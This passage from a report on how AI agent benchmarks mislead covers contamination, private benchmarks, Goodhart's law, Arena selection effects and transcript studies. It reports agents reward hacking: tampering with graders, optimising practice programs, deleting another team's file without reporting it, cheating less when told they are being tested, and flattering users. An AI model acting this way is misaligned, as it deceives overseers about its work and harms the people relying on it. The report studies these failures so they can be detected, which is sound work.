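| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 40 of 41 | 41 of 41 | 0.973 | 0.995 |
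| Cursor's agent with Composer 2.5 | 40 of 41 | 41 of 41 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39 of 41 | 40 of 41 | 0.951 | 0.973 |

A contaminated model should do better on the public tasks, and none did. That isn't surprising, since the benchmark was new and the models had little chance to train on it. Each agent also made only one run and scored close to the maximum, so a small contamination effect would not have shown up. The result is more useful as a baseline, because the two sets seem to have been about equally hard at the start. If a later model does much better on the public tasks, it has probably trained on them.

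Redrawing the numbers makes memorised answers useless, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of tasks from the same program. The model would then get better at these 41 kinds of problem, and its results on the private tasks wouldn't show that it had been trained on similar ones. The seed can also be used only once, because anyone can generate the same tasks after the operator discloses it. Detailed results would reveal the answers too, so Trashchenkov recommends publishing only totals for private tasks.

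Private tasks can have faulty graders like any others. On one new task, all three agents correctly identified the same faulty section of a power line, but the grader marked them wrong. The benchmark's own checks missed the error because the reference solver shared code with the grader and made the same mistake. This benchmark's grading code is public, so an outsider could have found the error. Companies that run private benchmarks usually publish much less.

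### CursorBench

CursorBench 3.0 tested editing, reorganising and repairing code. Later versions added planning, code review, following instructions and, in 4.0, long projects. Version 4.1 was current on December 1, 2026, and Cursor listed 12 models, most at several effort settings. The table shows some of these models, each with its best result.

| Model | Maker | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
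| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 65.4% | $10.67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 61.5% | $8.52 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 61.3% | $48.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58.1% | $11.88 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI and Cursor | 48.6% | $10.19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 48.4% | $1.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 40.9% | $7.60 |

Cursor has good arguments for using its own tasks. Jain says that public coding benchmarks concentrate on fixing bugs or solving puzzles, and that they either reject valid solutions or add artificial requirements to rule them out. Using private code also lets a company test agents under normal working conditions. An agent can search the web and the project's history, as it would for a customer, without finding the answer.

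Jain also reports that rankings on CursorBench match Cursor's live metrics more closely than rankings on public benchmarks do. Those metrics combine several signals about how users interact with the agent and how good its output is. Cursor hasn't said exactly which signals it uses, and nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison. Even if the claim is right, it concerns Cursor's users working in Cursor's harness, and another company's customers might prefer a different model.

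Cursor also sells models that it ranks. It trained Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 with SpaceXAI, part of SpaceX, which has bought Cursor. CursorBench is private, but Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses in a footnote that the model's training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage on the benchmark. Cursor said it didn't know how large the advantage was. It left the score out of its launch chart and removed the data for future models.

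Removing the codebase doesn't make the comparison equal. Grok 4.5's training data also included trillions of tokens (word fragments) of data from Cursor, much of it showing how developers work with agents, and CursorBench takes its tasks from such sessions. This familiarity probably makes the model more useful to Cursor's customers, but it may also make Grok look better than it would in another company's product. There is little sign that Cursor has rigged the ranking, since Grok 4.7 is only eighth of the 12 models, nearly 17 points behind the leader.

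A benchmark's owner can also change the ranking by accident. On version 4.0 of Cursor's benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its extra-high setting scored 53.1% and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting scored 52.9%. Version 4.1 changed some of the tasks on following instructions and gave agents more time. Argon then led by 56.5% to 49.9%, and its cost per task doubled. Argon may have benefited from the extra time, the changed tasks may have suited it better, or some of the difference may be luck. Outsiders can't tell which without the tasks and transcripts.

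A business dispute also keeps newer OpenAI models off CursorBench. OpenAI announced on August 28 that it would stop supplying Cursor, and *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says that Cursor will get none of OpenAI's future models. The newest OpenAI model on CursorBench is therefore GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who doesn't know that the newer GPT-6 Astra is missing might conclude that OpenAI has fallen far behind.

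### FrontierCode

GPT-6 Astra appears on FrontierCode, a private benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which Cognition announced in June. It had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each one.

The maintainers based the grading criteria on whether they would merge the agent's patch. Some criteria are *blockers*, meaning that a maintainer would reject a patch that failed one. Such a patch scores zero. Any other patch gets a weighted score that also counts lesser matters such as style. Besides running ordinary tests, the grader checks whether the agent changed more than it needed to. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes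 on broken code doesn't detect the bug. When a valid patch uses different names from the reference solution, a language model adapts the tests to fit.

In one task, the agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so tests of the program's behaviour would have passed. The maintainer had made this a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of those warnings. Some programmers would probably consider the fault minor, so the score depends on whose judgement the grader applies.

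Cognition tested the grading criteria by having each task's writers try to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and then try to write a valid solution that the grader would reject. The company says this made its grading more accurate than that of other benchmarks, but it describes its headline figure in two different ways. Lu, Pan and colleagues say in one place that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro, and in another that it makes 81% fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. Outsiders can't check either statement without access to the tasks.

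The solutions to unpublished tasks may already be public. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solution differed from the project's own public fix in 60% of the original tasks, which implies that the two matched in many of the others. Cognition raised that share to 80% in version 2.0. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition had already begun in version 1.1 to give a score of zero to agents that consulted web pages containing the solution.

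Cognition has the same conflict of interest as Cursor. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promoted the company's new model with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 and 64% cheaper. The same announcement reported that SWE-2 scored 27.3% on the public Terminal-Bench 4, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In October, Cognition released the harder FrontierCode 2.0 and published scores for eight models on both versions.

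| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth. This is more likely because version 1.1 was too easy to show how far most models were behind the top two than because Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the old tasks. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further. If that training had mainly taught it to do well on version 1.1, most of its lead over Kimi K3 should have disappeared on the new tasks, but the lead was 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0. The comparison can't rule out that Cognition's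 training suits its own style of grading, because both versions use much the same methods.

### Who can check a private test

The case for private company benchmarks is strongest when a company uses them for its own decisions. If Cursor fooled itself about which model serves its users best, it would mostly hurt itself. Once a company publishes the scores to promote a model, it has a reason to prefer some results to others, and it still chooses the tasks, the grader and the harness. Other companies have an interest in the scores too. Anthropic advertised Claude Fable 5 with its 72.9% on an earlier version of CursorBench, a record at the time.

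Scores on independent websites sometimes come from the company that runs the benchmark. Epoch AI, for example, takes its CursorBench and FrontierCode results from Cursor's and Cognition's own leaderboards. FrontierCode's results also come from several harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin. Cognition has offered to test any developer's model, which could add more models to the comparison, but Cognition would still control the grading.

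Independent groups can remove some of these conflicts. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research group, runs every model on SWE-bench Pro in the same harness, as described in its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. CAIS has no coding product to sell, but it uses the 731 public tasks, so leaks could still affect its scores.

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, an independent and largely private mathematics benchmark. But Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems. Few outsiders could have found those errors sooner, because most of the problems were secret. Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026, and scores rose while the ranking stayed much the same.

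Some of the drawbacks of secrecy are avoidable. An owner can publish the grading code and keep only the tasks private, as the power-systems benchmark does, or let an outside group inspect the tasks and run the test under a confidentiality agreement. It can also publish old tasks when it replaces them. Publishing old tasks would be harder for Cursor than for Cognition, since many of Cursor's tasks contain its own unpublished code.

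*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) publishes every command, code change and verdict from the first two rounds of a benchmark from the community around Ruby on Rails, a web framework. Anyone who doubts a score can check what the agent did and how the grader judged it. But the records also contain working solutions, which developers may collect as training data for the next models.

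## How optimising for a score makes it misleading

A score can mislead even if no answers have leaked and the grader makes no mistakes. When a developer tries many versions of an agent and publishes the best result, that version usually scores lower on new tasks. A product team has the same problem if it keeps rewriting a prompt until more of its own tasks pass.

Both are cases of *Goodhart's law*, which people usually quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's original version, in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, was that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. An agent's pass rate may be a good guide to its usefulness as long as nobody is working to raise the pass rate itself.

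### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens. They often occur together.

- *Regressional*: a score reflects both ability and luck, so choosing the highest score also selects for good luck. If a developer runs one agent ten times and reports the best run, the reported score will be too high.
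- *Extremal*: the measure follows the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. On SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken, a higher score can simply mean more fixed bugs up to 70%, but an agent can go beyond that only by passing broken tasks.
- *Causal*: someone raises the measure without touching whatever normally makes it go up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers, which tend to be both better and longer. An automatic grader may learn to reward length. A team can then raise its score by making the agent pad its answers, which makes them no more informative.
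- *Adversarial*: someone with a different goal acts on the measure. A buyer wants a good coding agent, but a developer may mainly want a high rank and tune the model to the benchmark. The agent can also be the adversary. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described its own models as too weak for this. Current agents aren't.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law *weak* if pushing a measure too far is merely useless, and *strong* if it does damage. They prove that the difference depends on the tails of the error, meaning how often the measure is very far from the goal. Luck on 500 sound tasks rarely moves a score by more than a few points. A loophole that lets an agent score 100% without solving anything is a much larger error, and a search for the highest score may find the agent best at exploiting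 it.

### The ability behind a score

The regressional form is always present, because no test measures ability exactly. It is also the easiest to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends "just use Bayes", which here means combining the score with what the tester already knows about similar systems.

Let *G* be an agent's true quality and *E* the error in its score, so that the score is *M* = *G* + *E*. Across all the agents under consideration, *G* has a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²(G). The error is also normal, with mean zero and variance *σ*²(E), and is independent of quality. The share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality is

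r = *σ*²(G) / (*σ*²(G) + *σ*²(E))

Now take the quantity *G* − r*M*. Its covariance with *M* is *σ*²(G) − r(*σ*²(G) + *σ*²(E)), which is zero. For variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so learning the score doesn't change the expected value of *G* − r*M*, which stays at *μ* − r*μ*. If the score turns out to be *m*, adding r*m* gives

expected quality = *μ* + r(*m* − *μ*)

On average, then, only a share r of an agent's lead over the mean is real.

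Suppose the online shop has tried many versions of its refund agent, and their true pass rates average 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 50 tasks, the standard error of a score is about 6.5 points, so r is 9/(9 + 42), or 0.18. A version that scores 76% has an expected true rate of only 71%. With 500 tasks, r rises to 0.68, and a version with the same score has an expected true rate of 74%.

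If every version is tested on the same number of tasks, this correction doesn't change their order, and the version with the highest score is still the best choice. The order can change when the number of tasks differs. For example, a score of 78% on 50 tasks gives an expected true rate of 71.4%, while 75% on 500 tasks gives 73.4%.

### The best of ten equal agents

Take ten versions of an agent that all have a true pass rate of 70%, and test each on 500 tasks with independent errors. The standard error of each score is 2.05 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

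70 + 1.54 × 2.05 ≈ 73%

The table gives the expected best score for other numbers of equal versions.

| Versions tried | 50 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 74% | 71% |
| 10 | 80% | 73% |
| 50 | 84% | 75% |

Developers usually run all versions on the same tasks, so the versions share part of the error, and picking the highest scorer inflates its score less than if the errors were independent. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran the Devstral-2 agent ten times on the same 500 tasks, its best run was 1.5 points above its average.

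Shipping the winner of such a contest does no harm, since the winner is as good as the others. But its score is misleading when compared with that of a rival agent that was tested only once. A rival with a true rate of 72% would score 72% on average and appear worse than the winner, whose true rate is 70%.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, this kind of selection led to a public dispute about Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a rating for each model. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

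*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million Arena contests and the records of 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers tested several unreleased versions at once under anonymous labels. The developers learned the scores, but Arena published only those of models that were released. Meta tested at least 27 versions before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The paper found no academic labs doing this.

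To estimate how much a developer can raise a score by testing many versions and keeping the best, researchers ran a simulation. Their paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain. A summary gives about 100 points for ten versions, but the main text gives about 50 points for 20.

They also ran an experiment on the real site, submitting two copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were identical. One got a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

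Arena objected that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. By its own analysis, a developer who tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain fades as new votes come in. It also argued that the difference between the ratings of the two identical copies was noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped.

Arena is right about the noise, but the noise is why picking the highest-scoring copy inflates the rating. Each copy's rating was uncertain by about 20 points in either direction, a standard error of roughly 10 points. With that much uncertainty, the highest rating among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average. That is more than Arena's figure and far less than the simulation's. Part of the simulated gain was real, because the simulated versions differed in quality and the developer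 could find a better one.

New votes reduce the part of the gain that is due to luck. If luck adds 11 points over the first 3,000 votes and those votes stay in the rating, another 3,000 should cut those 11 points to about 5.5. But new votes don't correct for a developer tuning its model to please Arena's voters.

Developers can do such tuning with Arena's own data, since they receive prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%. In an experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

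Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an LLM judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena. But Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that this correlation would hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts.

Neither side is neutral. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes Aya and competes on the leaderboard. They say they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of their models less often than its rivals. Arena says any developer could test as many versions as Arena had capacity for, and that in early 2025 it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, more than for xAI or OpenAI.

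### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of tuning for Arena came a few weeks before the study. Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, which Willison reproduces, gave a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the leaderboard, but Meta had released a different model.

After complaints, Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the contests showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Arena's *style control* setting adjusts ratings for features such as length and formatting. With it on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The standard version came 32nd when Arena tested it. Many models on the list had similar ratings, so the 30-place gap between the two versions may overstate their difference in quality.

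Arena said in a statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta denied that it had trained on test sets and attributed the uneven quality users saw to early technical problems. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

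The case combines the causal and adversarial forms of Goodhart's law. Voters may prefer longer and friendlier answers because such answers are often more helpful. A developer who wants votes can make answers longer and friendlier without making them more helpful.

### What Arena changed

Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Under an earlier version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, a rating was provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel before release. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026), the rating of any model that has been tested anonymously is provisional until enough people have voted after its release.

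A developer can also list a model up to two weeks before its public release, but must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it can test the released version. This rule would have applied to the Maverick substitution.

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the newest policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

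| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Not adopted; Arena gives private results only to the developer |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | No fixed number; the limit is Arena's capacity |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
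| List every retired model | Adopted |

Arena hasn't adopted the first recommendation, which is the most important. Willison objected in 2025 that developers who can test dozens of versions and keep the failures secret have a strong incentive to optimise for the rating. The requirement for fresh votes removes much of the luck from the published number, but developers can still use the private tests to learn what voters like.

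### Tuning on an internal set

The shop's team can fool itself in the same way, even though nobody publishes the refund agent's score. If it tries ten new prompts that are no better than the old one, the best of them could easily score 75 to 80% on the team's 50 tasks while the true rate stays at 70%. An automatic optimiser makes this worse because it can try hundreds of prompts in a night, running the tasks with each one and writing new prompts based on those that score best.

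A team can also write a prompt that fits the tasks too closely. Suppose the team adds the instruction "Ignore any claim that staff promised a refund" to pass the jacket task, where the promise is not on record. The agent now passes that task every time, but it also refuses customers when the promise is on record. Running the same task again would never reveal this, because the agent really has improved on that task. The team needs a new task in which the promise is on record.

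*OWE-Bench*, which Cole, Dimakis and colleagues published in November 2026, measures how much of an improvement on provided cases carries over to new ones. Agents work for hours on engineering problems such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, and they can test their work on the provided cases. The benchmark then scores the finished work on hidden cases and, for 21 of the 26 tasks, on the provided cases too. Fourteen models made eight attempts at each task.

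On average, the work scored 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones. The gap depended on how the two sets were related.

| Provided cases | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Come from the same source as the hidden cases | 10.6 points |
| Come with their answers | 20.9 points |
| Differ from the hidden cases by design | 23.8 points |

On five of the nine tasks in the first row, the gap was no more than 3.1 points. The average in the third row depends heavily on two tasks that required methods that would work on new machines or in new regions, where visible scores were 67 to 70 points too high. Without those two, the average is 9.0 points. So a difference between the visible and hidden cases doesn't always produce a large gap, but the visible score can be almost useless when the hidden cases require something that the visible ones never test.

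Tuning may not explain all of these gaps, because the hidden cases may be harder. But Cole and colleagues found clear examples of tuning. GPT-6.1 Sol was asked to make MicroPython, a small version of the Python language, run faster, but it sped up the practice programs instead of the part of MicroPython that runs all programs. In another task, Gemini 4 Argon reconstructed two example parts perfectly from drawings, then scored 0.14 and 0 out of 1 on two similar parts it hadn't seen.

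Visible scores were still useful for choosing among attempts and comparing models. When Cole and colleagues picked the attempt with the highest visible score out of eight, its hidden score was 6.4 points higher than that of a random attempt. This was about half the gain from picking the attempt with the highest hidden score. The 14 models also ranked in nearly the same order on visible and hidden cases, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The main exception was Argon, which had a 35-point gap between its visible and hidden scores and ranked fifth on visible cases but eighth on hidden ones.

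More checking by the agents didn't help. On two tasks, Cole and colleagues gave finished agents another hour. They told some to test each change on the provided cases and keep only improvements, and gave the others a neutral instruction. The first group's hidden scores were no better. A product team should likewise expect no benefit from running its 50 tasks more often without adding new ones.

### Why reuse did less harm to older benchmarks

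Researchers worried about overused test sets long before agents existed. Thousands of papers reported results on the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2019, Recht and colleagues tested existing image classifiers on newly collected images. The classifiers did worse than on the old images, but their ranking hardly changed. In the same year, Roelofs and colleagues studied Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. Competitors there see their scores on one part of the test data while they work, and a hidden part decides the final ranking. The difference between scores on the two parts was usually small.

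The results from *OWE-Bench* are partly similar. Scores drop on new cases, but the ranking mostly stays the same. When the new cases come from the same source, the drop is sometimes as small as on Kaggle.

The size of the test set probably explains some of the earlier resilience. The standard ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so the standard error near 70% accuracy is only 0.2 points, and the best of ten equally accurate classifiers would gain about 0.3 points from luck. On an internal set of 50 tasks, the corresponding gain is up to 10 points. An agent can also write code that works only for the cases it is given, whereas an image classifier only labels pictures. The older findings therefore offer little reassurance to a team that tunes an agent on a small set.

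### Agents that satisfy the grader without doing the task

Some agents raise their scores without doing the task, a behaviour known as *reward hacking*. In 2026, researchers found that leading agent benchmarks were vulnerable to it.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary jobs. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each version of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

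Gray Swan found very large differences between models.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If a model cheats in half of its runs, much of its score on a poorly protected benchmark may come from cheating. But how often a model cheats depends on the test scenarios. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a different set of tests and found cheating in about 10% of Fable 5.2's runs and 30% of Opus 5.5's, although Gray Swan had measured equal rates for the two models.

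Models may also behave better when they know someone is testing them. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. After peralice added a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls the results tentative. If the effect is common, measured rates of cheating will be too low for models that can recognise a test.

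A well-protected grader makes cheating much less likely to raise a score. In *OWE-Bench*, the grader runs on a separate system with its own clean copy of the checking code. Cole and colleagues found attempts to cheat in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%). None of the attempts to tamper with the grader raised a score, but eight other attempts earned some credit, which the team removed. Keeping it would not have changed any model's rank.

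Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, asked agents to improve published scientific models. In a pilot study, the agents worked directly in the original researchers' files and severely gamed the evaluation on five of the 12 tasks, for instance by reporting only favourable results. Zhong and colleagues note that this may not have been deliberate, since the files often didn't make clear how to measure success.

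For the main study, the team clarified the measures and kept the final test data away from the agents. A second agent did the scoring, and a third read the record of each run for signs of cheating and flagged none. The agents that read the records had caught every known case from the pilot, so the clean result is fairly credible. Because the team made all these changes together, the study can't show which of them mattered most.

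### Defences

The most direct defence is to score the chosen system on a hidden set of tasks that the team didn't use to choose it. If ten versions all have a true success rate of 70%, the winner may score 73% on the tasks used for selection, but its expected score on the hidden set is 70%. This works only while the team doesn't act on the hidden set's results. If the winner does badly and the team goes back to try ten more versions, the hidden set has become part of the tuning.

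A random split of old tasks corrects for luck, but it doesn't show how the agent handles new kinds of request. The refund team should include recent conversations in its test set, and perhaps some from a product line that the tuning tasks leave out. Splitting also makes a small team's scores less precise, since a score on 25 tasks has a standard error of about 9 points. Such a team may be better off using all 50 tasks for tuning and collecting a new batch before an important decision.

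The second defence is to limit the number of attempts. The limit has to be strict because the first few attempts bring most of the gain. On 500 tasks, reporting the best of ten equally good versions instead of testing just one adds about 3 points to the expected score, and going from ten to 50 adds only about 1.5 more. Even the limit of three that Singh and colleagues suggest would leave an expected gain of 1.7 points. If developers also report how many versions they tried and what each one scored, readers can judge how much of the winner's lead is luck.

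Using several measures makes tuning harder, because a trick that raises one of them often leaves the others unchanged or makes them worse. The refund team could track the pass rate together with the total amount refunded, the number of cases passed to staff, and later complaints. An agent that refunds everyone would do well on complaints and badly on the amount refunded. If the team combines the measures into one number by adding them and optimises that, the new target has the same weakness. User ratings have this weakness too. In 2025, OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o that had pleased users in tests was flattering them.

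None of these defences shows how an agent got its score, so someone also has to read the transcripts, including those from trials that passed. When there are thousands of long transcripts, a language model can read them first. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a model to look for cheating in the full record of each trial, and tests the model on examples people have already identified. NIST, the US standards agency, has people confirm every case of successful cheating it reports. Both warn that they may have missed some cases.

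A small team can start by reading the transcripts of trials that newly pass after a change, because these are the most likely to contain any shortcut the agent has found.

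## How well test scores predict results in use

A team can have fair tasks, an accurate grader and hidden tasks that no model has seen, and still misjudge its agent. The score shows how often the agent passes tasks of that kind, but the team wants to know how the agent will do in real work. A score can be right or wrong about three separate things:

- *Level*: an agent that passes 60% of the tests also succeeds at about 60% of real jobs.
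- *Order*: the agent with the higher score is also the more useful one.
- *Direction*: an update that raises the score also makes the product better.

Take a coding agent. Let *s* be the share of tasks on which its patch passes the tests, and *q* the share of those passing patches that the project's maintainers would accept. If they would reject every patch that fails the tests, then

accepted share = *s* × *q*

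The score *s* is close to the share of an agent's patches that maintainers would accept only if *q*, the share of passing patches they would accept, is close to 1. The score can still rank agents correctly if *q* is about the same for all of them, but the ranking can be wrong if *q* differs. Suppose agent A passes 64% of the tests and agent B passes 60%, and the maintainers would accept half of A's passing patches and 60% of B's. Then B gets 36% of its patches accepted and A only 32%. The score can also rise when an agent becomes less useful. If an update raises *s* from 60% to 66% but lowers *q* from 60% to 50%, the share of patches accepted falls from 36% to 33%.

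### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, reported how many of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified would satisfy a maintainer. They recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). The three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the oldest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the newest.

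The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or asked for changes and gave the main reason. METR didn't tell them which patches came from people.

Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this baseline, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

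After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below those from the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

The two gaps together imply average scores of about 58% from the tests, 23% from the maintainers, and 33% from the maintainers after adjustment. It is much more certain that a gap exists than how large it is. METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline, a rate of 68% on 47 patches, which has a standard error of almost 7 points. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true baseline were 54%, and about 30 points if it were 82%. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

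METR also tried a more generous standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The agents' scores under it were still only about half their test scores.

The study assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. METR checked 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch on only one task. Correcting for METR's estimate of wrong rejections hardly changed the result. However, the sample was small and not random, and OpenAI's audit found many SWE-bench Verified tests that reject valid solutions.

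### Order and direction in the merge study

Some maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or violations of the project's style rules. Others found that a patch had passed the tests but broke something else in the project or didn't fix the reported problem. The mix of reasons differed between models, so the study helps show whether test scores predict the ranking of models and the direction of change, as well as the level of performance.

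METR summarised each model's results as a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon, by the tests | Time horizon, by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
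| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but ties for last on the maintainers' decisions, and METR found its code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. The exact horizons are not very reliable, because few SWE-bench tasks are short enough to measure a horizon of a few minutes precisely. METR considers only the large overall difference between the two columns reliable. Still, the table shows how a buyer could pick the wrong model by comparing test scores that are close together.

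Nine more patches passed the tests with Claude Opus 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share that maintainers accepted barely improved, so the test results were a misleading guide to the improvement in use. Many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. This helps a developer who is willing to tidy up the code, but a team that merges patches without editing them would have gained very little.

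METR's evidence on long-run trends is weaker. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, but that difference is less than twice its standard error of 5.5. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when the comparison includes only models that led the field when they came out. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster. METR treats these results as only suggestive.

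The study also has limits that affect the main result. It covers one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model dates from September 2025. The maintainers reviewed old issues without the automatic checks that projects normally run on new code, and may have recognised some of the human patches. METR helped the agents by removing stray debugging files and telling the maintainers not to expect new tests.

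Most importantly, each agent had one attempt and no feedback. A human contributor whose patch breaks a style rule gets a comment and fixes it, and an agent could often do the same. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches. Its result concerns the use of a benchmark score as the share of issues an agent can resolve without help.

Cognition's FrontierCode applies a similar standard to newer models, and the best published score on version 2.0 was 45.5%. Its tasks are different and probably harder, so this score doesn't show whether the gap on SWE-bench Verified has closed.

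### Whether developers save time

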